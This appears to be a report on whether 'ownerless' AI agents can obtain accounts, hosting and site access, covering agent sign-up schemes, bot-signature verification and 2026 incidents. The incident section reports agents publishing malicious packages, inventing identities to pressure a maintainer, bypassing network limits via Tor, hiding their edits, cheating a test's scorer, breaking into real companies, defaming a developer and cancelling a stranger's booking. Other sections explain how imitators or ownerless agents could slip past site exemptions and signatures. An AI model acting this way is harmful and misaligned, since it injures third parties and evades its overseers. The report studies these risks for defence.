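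The limits may also loosen. Banks have a commercial reason for them, since an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account elsewhere. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* says this could threaten a cheap source of bank funding. Competitors have less reason to restrict agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood introduced trading by agents in May 2026.

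Maynard compares the dispute to one in the 2010s, when budgeting services such as Mint collected customers' bank passwords and copied data from the banks' websites. Banks resisted at first and later adopted standard connections. If agents follow the same course, banks will eventually let them move money through approved channels, but a customer with a verified identity will probably still have to authorise the connection.

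### The inherited exemption

A site that wants to admit only some agents needs a way to recognise them. Maynard says sites now mostly do this by matching a pattern of technical details and behaviour that a known agent tends to produce. A site might let any visitor with that pattern skip the CAPTCHA. That rule would also exempt anything else that produces the pattern, including imitators the site never decided to trust.

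Walmart's trouble with Muse shows how a shop could end up in this position. A shop whose CAPTCHA stops an agent it has agreed to admit might exempt browsers that behave like that agent, though Walmart hasn't said that it did this. A ticket reseller's bot could then get through by copying the behaviour. An ownerless agent running the same software might get through without copying anything.

An imitator can inherit an exemption most easily when the customers' agents it was made for are hard for a site to identify, because the rule then has less to check. Muse works from Meta's cloud, so a shop could require a connection from Meta's network as well as the right behaviour, and an agent on a rented server couldn't easily meet that condition. A dot working on a customer's own computer could connect from any home in the country, so a rule that admits it by its pattern of behaviour has to accept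 home connections in general, including those that an ownerless agent can rent from a proxy company.

The cost of exempting an imitator depends on what the exemption lets it do. Suppose that 2.4 per cent of exempted visits come from imitators, as with the requests under PerplexityBot's name, and that every imitator is abusive. Over 1,000 visits, the invented shop from earlier earns 2 dollars on each of the 976 genuine visits and loses 20 dollars on each of the other 24, for a net gain of 1,472 dollars. The hosting company earns the same on genuine visits but loses 500 dollars on each abusive one, for a net loss of 10,048 dollars. By the break-even rule from the base-rate example, the shop loses money on the exemption once imitators make more than about 9 per cent of exempted visits, and the hosting company does once they make more than about 0.4 per cent.

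The share of imitators would probably rise above 2.4 per cent, because an exemption gives others more reason to copy the pattern. The shop could accept nearly four times as many imitators before losing money. The hosting company would lose money even at 2.4 per cent, so it has little reason to offer an exemption based on a pattern alone. If sites follow these incentives, an ownerless agent will find inherited exemptions mostly on pages it could already get into cheaply, and seldom where it could rent a server.

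Maynard recommends deciding how to treat agents separately for each part of a site. A shop could let any agent browse the catalogue but check every attempt to pay for signs of automation. The browsing exemption then wouldn't help an imitator at the checkout. Akamai sells the tools for making such distinctions, but the banks' October restrictions follow the same principle by allowing some reading and refusing transfers.

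Abusive users can reach a site through an agent that the site correctly recognises. Thousands of customers may share one assistant, and a site that sees only the assistant must admit or block them all. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one user, to act against a single account behind a shared agent without blocking its other customers. This makes it harder for an ownerless agent to hide among the customers of a service that supplies the code, but it doesn't affect one that imitates a silent agent, from which sites expect no code.

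## Accounts and hosting that services now offer directly to agents

A service that wants agents as customers can build a separate sign-up for them without loosening its ordinary one. Several companies did so in 2026, mostly to sell hosting and related services to people who write software with AI. An ownerless agent needs the same services to keep running, so easier access to them could matter more than access to a shop's catalogue. Some of the new sign-ups still require a customer on file and only spare that customer the forms. Others let an agent start with nobody on file, but they give it few resources and end its access quickly.

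### Opening an account through Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which sells website hosting and protection, launched a sign-up process for agents, designed with the payment company Stripe. Cloudflare (2026) explains that an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token (a code that lets a program control the account) before it can put software online. People used to get these by clicking through web pages. An agent can now get all three in one session and also buy a web address.

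The customer first signs in to Stripe and installs Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for setting up outside services. The agent uses the tool to search a machine-readable catalogue that Cloudflare and the other providers publish. When the agent chooses a Cloudflare service, Stripe vouches for the customer's identity. If the customer's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the customer has to approve the agent's access to it. If it doesn't, Cloudflare immediately creates an account and sends back a token.

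Stripe handles payment similarly, giving Cloudflare a token that stands for the customer's card so that the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to 100 dollars a month with each provider, with no overall limit across providers. Stripe's documentation lists more than 60 providers and gives an example in which three can charge 100 dollars each, for a total of 300. Kernel, which supplies browsers for agents, says that its own default is often 50 dollars and that charges above the limit fail.

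InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms, setting up billing and deciding which changes to merge into the software. The last is unrelated to the account. Accepting the terms may not need a person. Cloudflare says a human must accept its terms of service, but Stripe's tool has a setting for scripts and agents that accepts a provider's terms without a confirmation prompt.

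InfoQ also noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered nothing comparable to the new sign-up on their clouds and still required a person to create the account.

### Who answers for the agent

The customer remains responsible regardless of who accepted the terms. Stripe's developer terms, published in March (Stripe, 2026), require the customer to be an adult who can enter into a contract. The customer must also treat everything the agent buys as their own purchase, even if they never authorised it or it resulted from a bug or a hallucination. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the agent mistakenly took the domain superseal.cc when the prompt asked for superseal.club.

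A provider can therefore identify somebody to pursue, but only as reliably as Stripe can. Stripe may share the customer's name, email address and account number with the provider, and its terms say it "may verify" the customer's identity. The sign-up adds nothing to the details Stripe holds, so if those are false, Cloudflare receives false details too.

Cloudflare also invites other platforms with signed-in users to take Stripe's role, so how well owners are identified will depend on which platforms Cloudflare accepts. Stripe is building a version for such platforms and so far admits only those it has approved. According to Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, the account owner may have to supply a legal name, a date of birth and a code sent by email. Some owners can skip the separate Stripe login and its phone code because the platform has already checked who they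 are. The platform must also get fresh approval from an authorised user before it sets up a service, registers a payment method or raises a spending limit.

An ownerless agent that has never had a customer gains little from this. It would first need a Stripe account, and Stripe tells agents to stop and wait for the user if the tool opens a browser for sign-in. An agent could ignore that instruction, but it would still face Stripe's account controls. If it got past them, it could use providers' free plans without a card, since Stripe requires a payment method only for paid plans. But it could have got most of those free plans anyway through the providers' ordinary sign-ups.

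An agent gains more if it keeps running after its customer dies. Stripe's terms make the customer solely responsible for ending an agent's authority, which a dead customer can't do. A provider also stays linked to the Stripe account until somebody removes the link. So the agent could open accounts with providers the customer never used. Before, it would have needed to get through each provider's sign-up using the customer's card.

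Its money would still be limited. MiniMax put the cost of running its M2.5 model at a dollar an hour. At that rate, 100 dollars buys 100 hours from one model provider, or about a seventh of a month. The charges end when the card expires or the bank freezes it. But the customer sets the spending limit with the same tool the agent uses, so the limit protects better against an agent's mistakes than against an agent that ignores its instructions.

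The arrangement also makes such an agent easier to stop. An executor who finds the Stripe account can see in one place which providers are charging it, instead of searching through years of email. Stripe can suspend anyone's use of the tool at any time, and its agreement with providers (Stripe, 2026) bars them from trying to use a revoked payment token. An executor could overlook any of five hosting accounts that an agent had opened separately. If Stripe pays for all five, one revocation cuts off the money, although anything on a free plan could keep running.

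Rami Banna, who leads Stripe Projects, says the company wanted to remove the human steps because agents could write software but had trouble setting up the accounts it needed. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, he reports that agents made up nearly 40 per cent of the traffic to Stripe's documentation and sent 70 per cent of certain requests made through its command-line tool. The safeguards he describes include spending limits, a combined view of costs and separate credentials for test and live versions of a product. These protect customers from their own agents, but none of them checks whether an agent still has a customer.

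### An hour of hosting with nobody on file

Seven weeks later, on 19 June, Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts, which an agent can use without a customer for up to an hour. The agent can deploy a Worker (a small program that runs on Cloudflare's servers) without signing up or signing in. The agent learns of the option from Cloudflare's software, so the customer doesn't need to know about it.

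The agent receives a working web address and a link for claiming the account. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, somebody must open the link, sign in or create an account, and complete the claim within 60 minutes. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the temporary account and everything in it. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Willison (2026) describes trying the feature two days after launch. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 build a small tool that follows web redirects, and the deployment worked as advertised. He added that the feature is just as useful to people without agents.

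During that hour there may be no accountable party. Cloudflare's software displays a notice that continuing means accepting the terms of service, but when an agent works alone, only the agent is there to accept them. Cloudflare is stricter with platforms that create temporary accounts for their visitors, requiring them to get each visitor to accept the terms first.

Cloudflare requires a proof of work instead of a sign-up. The visitor's computer must scramble a piece of data, scramble the result, and so on in a long chain. Each step needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. The example in the documentation has 8,000 segments of 2,000 steps, or 16 million steps, which an ordinary computer would probably finish in well under a minute. The proof of work slows the creation of accounts in bulk, but it doesn't identify anyone. Cloudflare also limits how fast anyone can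 create these accounts and may reject requests that fail other abuse checks.

A temporary account provides much less than an agent needs to keep running. It can hold 1,000 files of up to 5 megabytes each and one 100-megabyte database. In total, that is about half a per cent of the terabyte that a large model's weights take up, and the list of supported products includes no hardware for running a model. An ownerless agent could use the account to publish a page or a small program, but it would still have to run somewhere else. If it sold anything from that page, the page would go offline an hour later.

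Temporary accounts also close unless somebody claims them, whereas an ordinary account whose owner disappears stays open until somebody closes it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) credits this design with limiting the risks from abandoned resources. It also quotes Ronald Simons, the founder of Treenia, who asks how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for what agents build. Claiming an account doesn't fully resolve this, because anyone who has the link can take over the account, and Cloudflare's instructions for claiming mention only a Cloudflare login. Accountability for a claimed account therefore depends on Cloudflare's ordinary sign-up.

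Cloudflare's reasons are partly competitive. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque write in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that agents increasingly work in the background with no person present, and that an agent stuck at a login page may choose another host. They also argue that agents learn by trial and error, so they need an easy way to put a program online, look at the result and try again. An hour is long enough to do this.

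### Free hosting and its abuse before 2026

The clearest warning about abuse concerns Drop, a sister product that Cloudflare launched on 8 July. Drop puts a website online when somebody drags a folder onto a page, again with an hour to claim it. PhishFort's *How Cloudflare Drop Turned Trusted CDNs Into Phishing Hosts* warns that criminals can use that anonymous hour to host phishing pages, which are fake login pages that collect people's passwords. PhishFort sells a service that removes such pages.

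Its evidence comes from older products, and none of it involves Drop or temporary accounts. Before Drop existed, the security company Fortra recorded a 104 per cent rise in phishing on Cloudflare Workers in a year and a 198 per cent rise on Pages, another Cloudflare hosting product. Criminals also ran a fake-invoice campaign on the rival host Vercel from November 2025 to January 2026. These cases show that free hosting attracts phishing even when it requires an account.

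The 60-minute limit on temporary accounts matters much less to a phisher than to an ownerless agent. PhishFort estimates that hosts commonly take hours to act on a report, so a phishing page that expires after 60 minutes may last nearly as long as one that a host removes. A phisher can collect a few passwords in an hour, but an agent needs hosting for longer than that to keep running. If criminals start to use temporary accounts heavily, that would therefore be weak evidence that the accounts help ownerless agents survive.

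An agent could already get more hosting than this for free. Xcitium's *Cloudflare Services Abused* says that the free Workers plan can handle about 100,000 visits a day and that attackers were using it for phishing. That plan requires an account, but the account doesn't disappear after an hour. Free trials were open to similar abuse. Cloudflare says it hears from customers who gain 1,000 users in a month, then find that more than half are fake identities that use up the free trial and vanish. Those figures are an illustration, not a measurement, but the problem is familiar enough that Cloudflare sells a product to address it.

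Temporary accounts let an agent skip one sign-up. Because phone codes are cheap, this saves a capable agent only a little money and some time. It could matter more to an agent that can't complete a sign-up at all, which would gain an hour of hosting. But that agent also couldn't claim the account to keep it.

### A sign-up file that any service can publish

The Stripe arrangement works only with providers that have joined it. WorkOS, which sells login systems to software businesses, wants agents to be able to register anywhere. In May, its *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) introduced auth.md, a text file that a service publishes on its website to tell agents how to open an account. Auth.md also includes rules for the messages that agents and services exchange. WorkOS describes it as a specification, not a standard approved by the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical rules.

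A service can accept three kinds of registration, and they differ a great deal in how much it learns about who is responsible.

The most demanding method requires the company that runs the agent to sign a statement that the agent is acting for a particular user. The service checks the signature and matches the statement to an existing or new user. This works only if the service has chosen to trust the company and the company knows who its users are. An ownerless agent running on its own server has no such company to sign for it.

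Another kind uses a six-digit code. The service emails the user, who reads the code on a web page and gives it to the agent. The agent can't use the account until it sends the code back to the service. Like an ordinary email confirmation, this shows that somebody can get into the mailbox, so an ownerless agent would face about the same obstacle as at any free trial that asks for an email address.

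The loosest form of registration is an anonymous start. The service immediately gives the agent a credential with whatever permissions the service chooses, and a user can claim the registration later to get more. Until somebody claims the registration or it expires, nobody is accountable for the agent. How useful this is to an ownerless agent depends on the permissions. A free server for a month would help it much more than a few free search queries.

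A list of services that use auth.md therefore doesn't show how many admit ownerless agents. WorkOS's sponsored post *Agents Need Auth. There’s Now a Spec for It* names Cloudflare, Firecrawl and Resend as adopters, but any of them could support the code and still refuse anonymous agents.

WorkOS argues that with existing sign-ups, an agent must either give up or ask the user to stop working, create an account by hand and paste in a key. It says that agents' traffic sets off "every fraud signal we've built", and it wants agents to register openly instead of posing as humans. WorkOS's *auth.md* offers credentials that a service can restrict, audit, set to expire and revoke. These safeguards make it easier to remove an agent that misbehaves, but a quiet agent that stays within its permissions gives the service no reason to use them.

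### Access that lasts

Only some of these routes could support an agent for more than a short time:

| Route | Who answers for the agent | How long access lasts | What was already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up through Stripe | The Stripe customer | Until the customer, the provider or Stripe ends it | The same accounts, through each provider's own sign-up |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | Possibly nobody, until somebody claims it | 60 minutes if unclaimed | Longer free hosting, with an account |
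| auth.md with a signed statement | The user named by the agent's company | Set by the service | An ordinary customer account |
| auth.md with an emailed code | Whoever controls the mailbox | Set by the service | Free trials that confirm an email address |
| auth.md with an anonymous start | Possibly nobody, until somebody claims it | Until the registration expires, if unclaimed | Varies with the permissions |

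Most of the routes that can give an agent lasting accounts require a customer or at least a mailbox, and the one that supplies money requires a payment method. Where nobody has to take responsibility for the agent, access is either short-lived or as limited as the service chooses. So far, these routes don't materially lower the barrier for ownerless agents, except perhaps for one that inherits a working Stripe account.

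Stripe's catalogue includes services made specifically for agents, such as AgentMail for email, AgentPhone for communications and Here.now for hosting. An agent that buys from them through Stripe still has a Stripe customer behind it. But Stripe's terms cover only purchases made through its tool. A provider that also sells directly can decide for itself whether to ask who the customer is, so it might accept an agent without an owner. That decision matters more for a mailbox than for a web page that disappears in an hour, because other services keep sending codes and notices to the mailbox for as long as the agent has accounts with them.

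Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, could remove the need for a card, but not necessarily the need for an account. A seller can accept stablecoins and still require a confirmed email address or an identity document. Qu and colleagues mention sellers of model access that accept cryptocurrency, but those sellers may have other requirements.

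A seller that gave model access to any funded wallet would help an ownerless agent more than any sign-up in the table, because the model is the agent's largest expense and the access would last as long as the agent could pay.

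## What barriers rogue agents met in the incidents of 2026

The agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 never had to pay for a model, because a laboratory or a private user was already paying. But they went after things nobody had given them, such as accounts, credentials and access to other people's computers. None of these agents was ownerless, but an ownerless agent would need many of the same things and meet many of the same barriers. The agents got in by signing up as ordinary users, using credentials they found or exploiting software flaws. None of the published reports describes an agent using a sign-up that a service had built for agents.

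### Opening an account at PyPI

The fullest record of an agent dealing with account controls comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in its tests had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

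In one run, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free phone number service, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, all of which failed. It finally found a free email provider, presumably one that didn't require a phone number, and used an address from it to open the PyPI account.

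The phone check stopped the model at one email provider, but PyPI accepted an address from another. The model had no money, but phone codes are cheap, so an ownerless agent with a funded wallet might have passed the phone check too.

An agent mailbox service that didn't require a phone number would have saved the model some searching, but it wouldn't have let the model do anything it didn't manage anyway.

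PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent some of the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

PyPI presumably removed the package because it was malicious, not because an agent had published it. A harmless package from the same account might have stayed online, even if no one was accountable for it.

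### Fake identities on GitHub

An agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

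In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent created a GitHub account, researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

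Getting the accounts seems to have been the easy part. The fake identities were meant to persuade someone to trust a stranger's code, and making sign-up easier for agents wouldn't have changed that person's decision.

GitHub's network restrictions hindered the agent, which bypassed some of them using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But the Tor traffic set off an alarm at AISI on the morning of 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. An ownerless agent on a rented server would have no operator watching its traffic, although its hosting company might notice.

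One agent also left public messages on GitHub that explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so they could skip sign-up, much like an agent that inherits a dead owner's accounts. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, so at least some of it outlasted the runs.

### An operator who stayed anonymous

Another agent caused trouble on GitHub without hiding that it was software. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, which are associated with OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions. The agent, which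 called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog.

Shambaugh complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" to whoever ran the agent. The operator came forward six days after the attack appeared, but only anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the operator's statement to mid-February. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location but chose not to publish them.

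MJ Rathbun had an operator who could switch it off, so it wasn't ownerless. But Shambaugh couldn't find anyone to hold responsible, and even the operator's statement didn't include a name. GitHub may have had more information about the operator, such as an email address.

The agent appears to have needed little supervision. Shambaugh used its GitHub records to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He later estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The operator claimed to have mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words.

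MJ Rathbun's set-up also suggests how an ownerless agent might avoid scrutiny from model providers. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw all of its activity, according to its operator. This may not have mattered much here, because the published instructions were fairly tame. They included having strong opinions and not backing down, but none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

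MJ Rathbun worked on GitHub through a command-line tool, so it didn't need a disguised browser. The main barrier it met was matplotlib's rule about human involvement, which kept its code out but couldn't prevent it from publishing its attack as a blog post. It kept offering code to other projects afterward. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. Without an operator, Shambaugh would have had to persuade GitHub or the agent's hosting company to act.

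### Ways in that needed no new account

In the attack on Hugging Face, account controls mattered much less. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models, running with reduced safeguards, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and reached other companies' systems. The main model involved was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

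*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat at every task in the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat.

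Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agents used such boards to exchange credentials and ways to exploit software. OpenAI's staff wiped the first board while dealing with a server outage, before they knew it existed, but the agents had another within two days.

OpenAI reported that the agents made limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that refused to take part because it thought another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had used it to upload malicious datasets.

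The credentials had already been revoked when OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, realised that its agents were behind the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI discovered this when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

The other two break-ins that Anthropic found were technically simpler and relied on basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords or credentials left on a public page. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it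 concluded that the target was real.

The Australian booking case arose from ordinary use, not a laboratory or hacking test. A man asked his AI assistant to book a popular fitness class, and it found a way to book him much further ahead than the gym allowed. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that he then asked whether it could move him to the top of a waiting list. The assistant found that the software didn't check who was cancelling a place, so it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man from fourth to third. He told the assistant to undo this, but it couldn't.

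The gym's software had a customer on file but still let his agent cancel a stranger's place. Knowing that the visitor was an agent, or who owned it, would have made it easier to complain afterwards, but preventing the cancellation required checking that the place belonged to the customer whose agent was cancelling it. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to test their software for such flaws and authenticate users properly.

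A site that refuses agents would still be exposed to these attacks if its software had the same flaws. Such attacks might also let an ownerless agent use computers without renting them, an alternative that the substitution argument usually leaves out. But Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out, so its incidents don't show whether an agent could keep running on a computer it had broken into.

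### The barriers that don't depend on an owner

In several cases, the agent's operator or the agent itself ended the incident. An ownerless agent would have no operator to do this, so the table separates what outsiders did from what happened on the agent's side.

| Case | Who ran the agent | How it got access | What outsiders did | What happened on the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Software flaws and credentials | The credentials stopped working | OpenAI investigated and learned that its agents were responsible |
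| Company with the fictional target's name | Anthropic | Weaknesses in the company's systems | No reported barrier | Anthropic found the runs in a later review |
| PyPI package | Anthropic | Ordinary sign-up with a free email address | PyPI removed the package after about an hour | Anthropic found the run in a later review |
| Company found by scanning | Anthropic | Exposed credentials and a software flaw | No reported barrier | The agent stopped itself |
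| Malicious code on GitHub | AISI | Accounts under invented identities | A maintainer refused the code | AISI stopped all the runs |
| Fitness-class booking | A private user | The user's access and a missing check | No reported barrier | The user objected, but too late |
| Attack on Shambaugh | An anonymous operator | The agent's own accounts, used openly | A maintainer had already refused its code | The agent went quiet after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown |

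Outsiders put up a barrier in four of the seven cases, each time after the agent already had some access. The Hugging Face credentials stopped working, PyPI removed a package, and two maintainers refused code. The only sign-up check that visibly stopped an agent was the phone check at Mythos 5's first email provider, and the model found another provider. This is consistent with the earlier cost comparison, in which fast removal could matter more than a strict sign-up. But outsiders put up these four barriers in response to attacks or unwanted code, so an ownerless agent that caused no trouble might never meet them.

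Most of the victims were little help in finding the agents either. Anthropic had reached two of its three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the break-in. AISI had to tell GitHub what its agents had done.

Model providers might have stopped some of these agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. Anthropic says the safeguards on the models it sells would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. Both companies are describing their own products, and nobody can rerun the incidents to check. If they are right, an ownerless agent would face a serious barrier to hacking unless it ran its own copy of a model.

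The fitness-class agent and MJ Rathbun presumably used models with their normal safeguards on. Both still harmed somebody, although their actions were much less like a conventional cyberattack. Safeguards designed to detect hacking may not stop an agent that cancels a booking or writes an unpleasant blog post.

### Why there is no clear case of an ownerless agent

None of these incidents involved an ownerless agent that paid for its own computing. They give no evidence that a fully self-sovereign agent has appeared since Qu and colleagues wrote in April, but they are a poor sample for judging whether one has.

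Most of the agents ran on computers that a laboratory controlled, in hacking tests with some safeguards removed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. Neither rate applies to agents in ordinary use.

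The models may also have behaved differently because they thought they were in a test. Mythos 5 recognised early that publishing the PyPI package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided that the whole environment was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. AISI is uncertain how far its agents realised that their targets were real. An agent that knew it was facing real people might have been more careful, or tried harder to hide.

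These agents were trying to finish tasks, and none of the reports describes an agent trying to sustain itself independently. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to publish one package. It didn't have to keep the number, earn income or renew a server. The self-replication tests cover more of those steps, but in simulated conditions.

Undetected cases are the hardest gap to fill. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts of its own models' work. OpenAI had similar records but still took a long time to understand what was happening. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's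 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

No company would search an ownerless agent's transcripts, and victims who noticed a strange account or a stolen password might blame an ordinary criminal. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no such agent exists, though it counts against the idea that such agents are common and conspicuous.

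Of the agents in these incidents, MJ Rathbun came closest to working independently, but it had no obvious way to pay its bills. It was offering its code to open-source projects for free. Within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, somebody launched a cryptocurrency in its name. Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably trying to profit from the publicity.

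## Whether verified and anonymous lanes isolate unaccountable agents

MJ Rathbun used its GitHub account openly, and Shambaugh still couldn't find out who ran it. A verified lane is meant to prevent this by giving easier access to agents that prove who is responsible for them. The usual proof is a cryptographic signature, but any agent can produce one, including an ownerless one. Whether the lane keeps ownerless agents out therefore depends on who decides which signatures to trust, who can withdraw that trust, and what happens to visitors who don't sign. American phone companies and the large email services have dealt with the same problem for years, with mixed results.

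### How an agent signs a request

The leading method is called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The method has four steps:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them.
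2. The operator publishes the public key on a web page, normally at a fixed address on its own domain.
3. The agent uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request. These include the name of the site, the address of the key page, and the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.

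Let $K(u)$ be the set of keys published at address $u$. A site that receives signed parts $m$ with signature $s$ accepts them under key $k$ at time $t$ if

$$k \in K(u), \qquad \text{Verify}(k, m, s) = 1, \qquad t < t_{\text{expires}}$$

An agent with no owner can meet all three conditions.

A signature that covers only the name of the site works for every page on it, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* says that a minute is often long enough. An agent can also sign the address of the particular page, but the draft doesn't require this.

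Web Bot Auth isn't a standard yet. The revision history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that a working group took up the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Software hasn't kept up with changes to the draft, either. As of June, Cloudflare's instructions ruled out the format that the September draft requires for one part of the signature.

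Adoption is also "early and uneven", according to Edge Network, which notes that Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from Googlebot, its search crawler. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced the first agents that Cloudflare would recognise by their signatures: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and agents that use browsers rented from Browserbase and Anchor Browser. OpenAI's dots stop signing when they work through a customer's own computer. A few large products can't make separation work if other agents don't sign, since in the earlier example 96 per cent of agent sessions had to carry signatures before an automation flag was right even half the time.

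### An ownerless agent can sign too

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

To sign, an ownerless agent would need a key pair, which any computer can generate, and a web page. An agent whose owner has died could keep using the owner's key and domain as long as the domain stays registered. If sites block its address, it can publish a new key somewhere else. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant to let honest agents identify themselves to sites from one visit to the next.

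A signature is therefore most useful to a site that keeps records, because the site can treat the agent at a given address according to how it behaved on earlier visits. The site has no such record for a new agent, so somebody has to decide which newcomers to trust.

Cloudflare makes that decision for many websites. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two requirements, which now cover both agents and ordinary bots. The operator must identify the bot honestly, either by signature or by one of two older methods based on network addresses. The bot must also behave well, which includes following a site's instructions to crawlers, making requests at a reasonable rate and not attacking anyone. Operators apply through a form, and the dashboard doesn't show why an application was rejected. Cloudflare removes bots that break the rules, for example if their traffic doesn't match their stated purpose.

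Both requirements concern conduct, and the published rules include no check of the operator's legal identity. A well-behaved ownerless agent might therefore qualify if it could complete the form. There is also no obvious reason an agent would lose its place if the owner who registered it died.

An ownerless agent might not need to register. The signed agents that Lee describes mostly work through a company that supplies the browser and signs their requests. If an ownerless agent opened an account with such a company, its requests would carry the company's valid signature. The main obstacle would be the company's account controls. Cloudflare calls these companies "intermediaries" and warns that a site may trust the company without trusting all its customers. It is experimenting with passing on information about the customer behind each request, but the site would still know only as much about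 the customer as the company does.

Being on the list doesn't guarantee entry. Cloudflare's own rental browsers sign their requests, but its bot-detection product still gives them the lowest possible score, which marks them as automated. Each site's operator then decides what to do with them.

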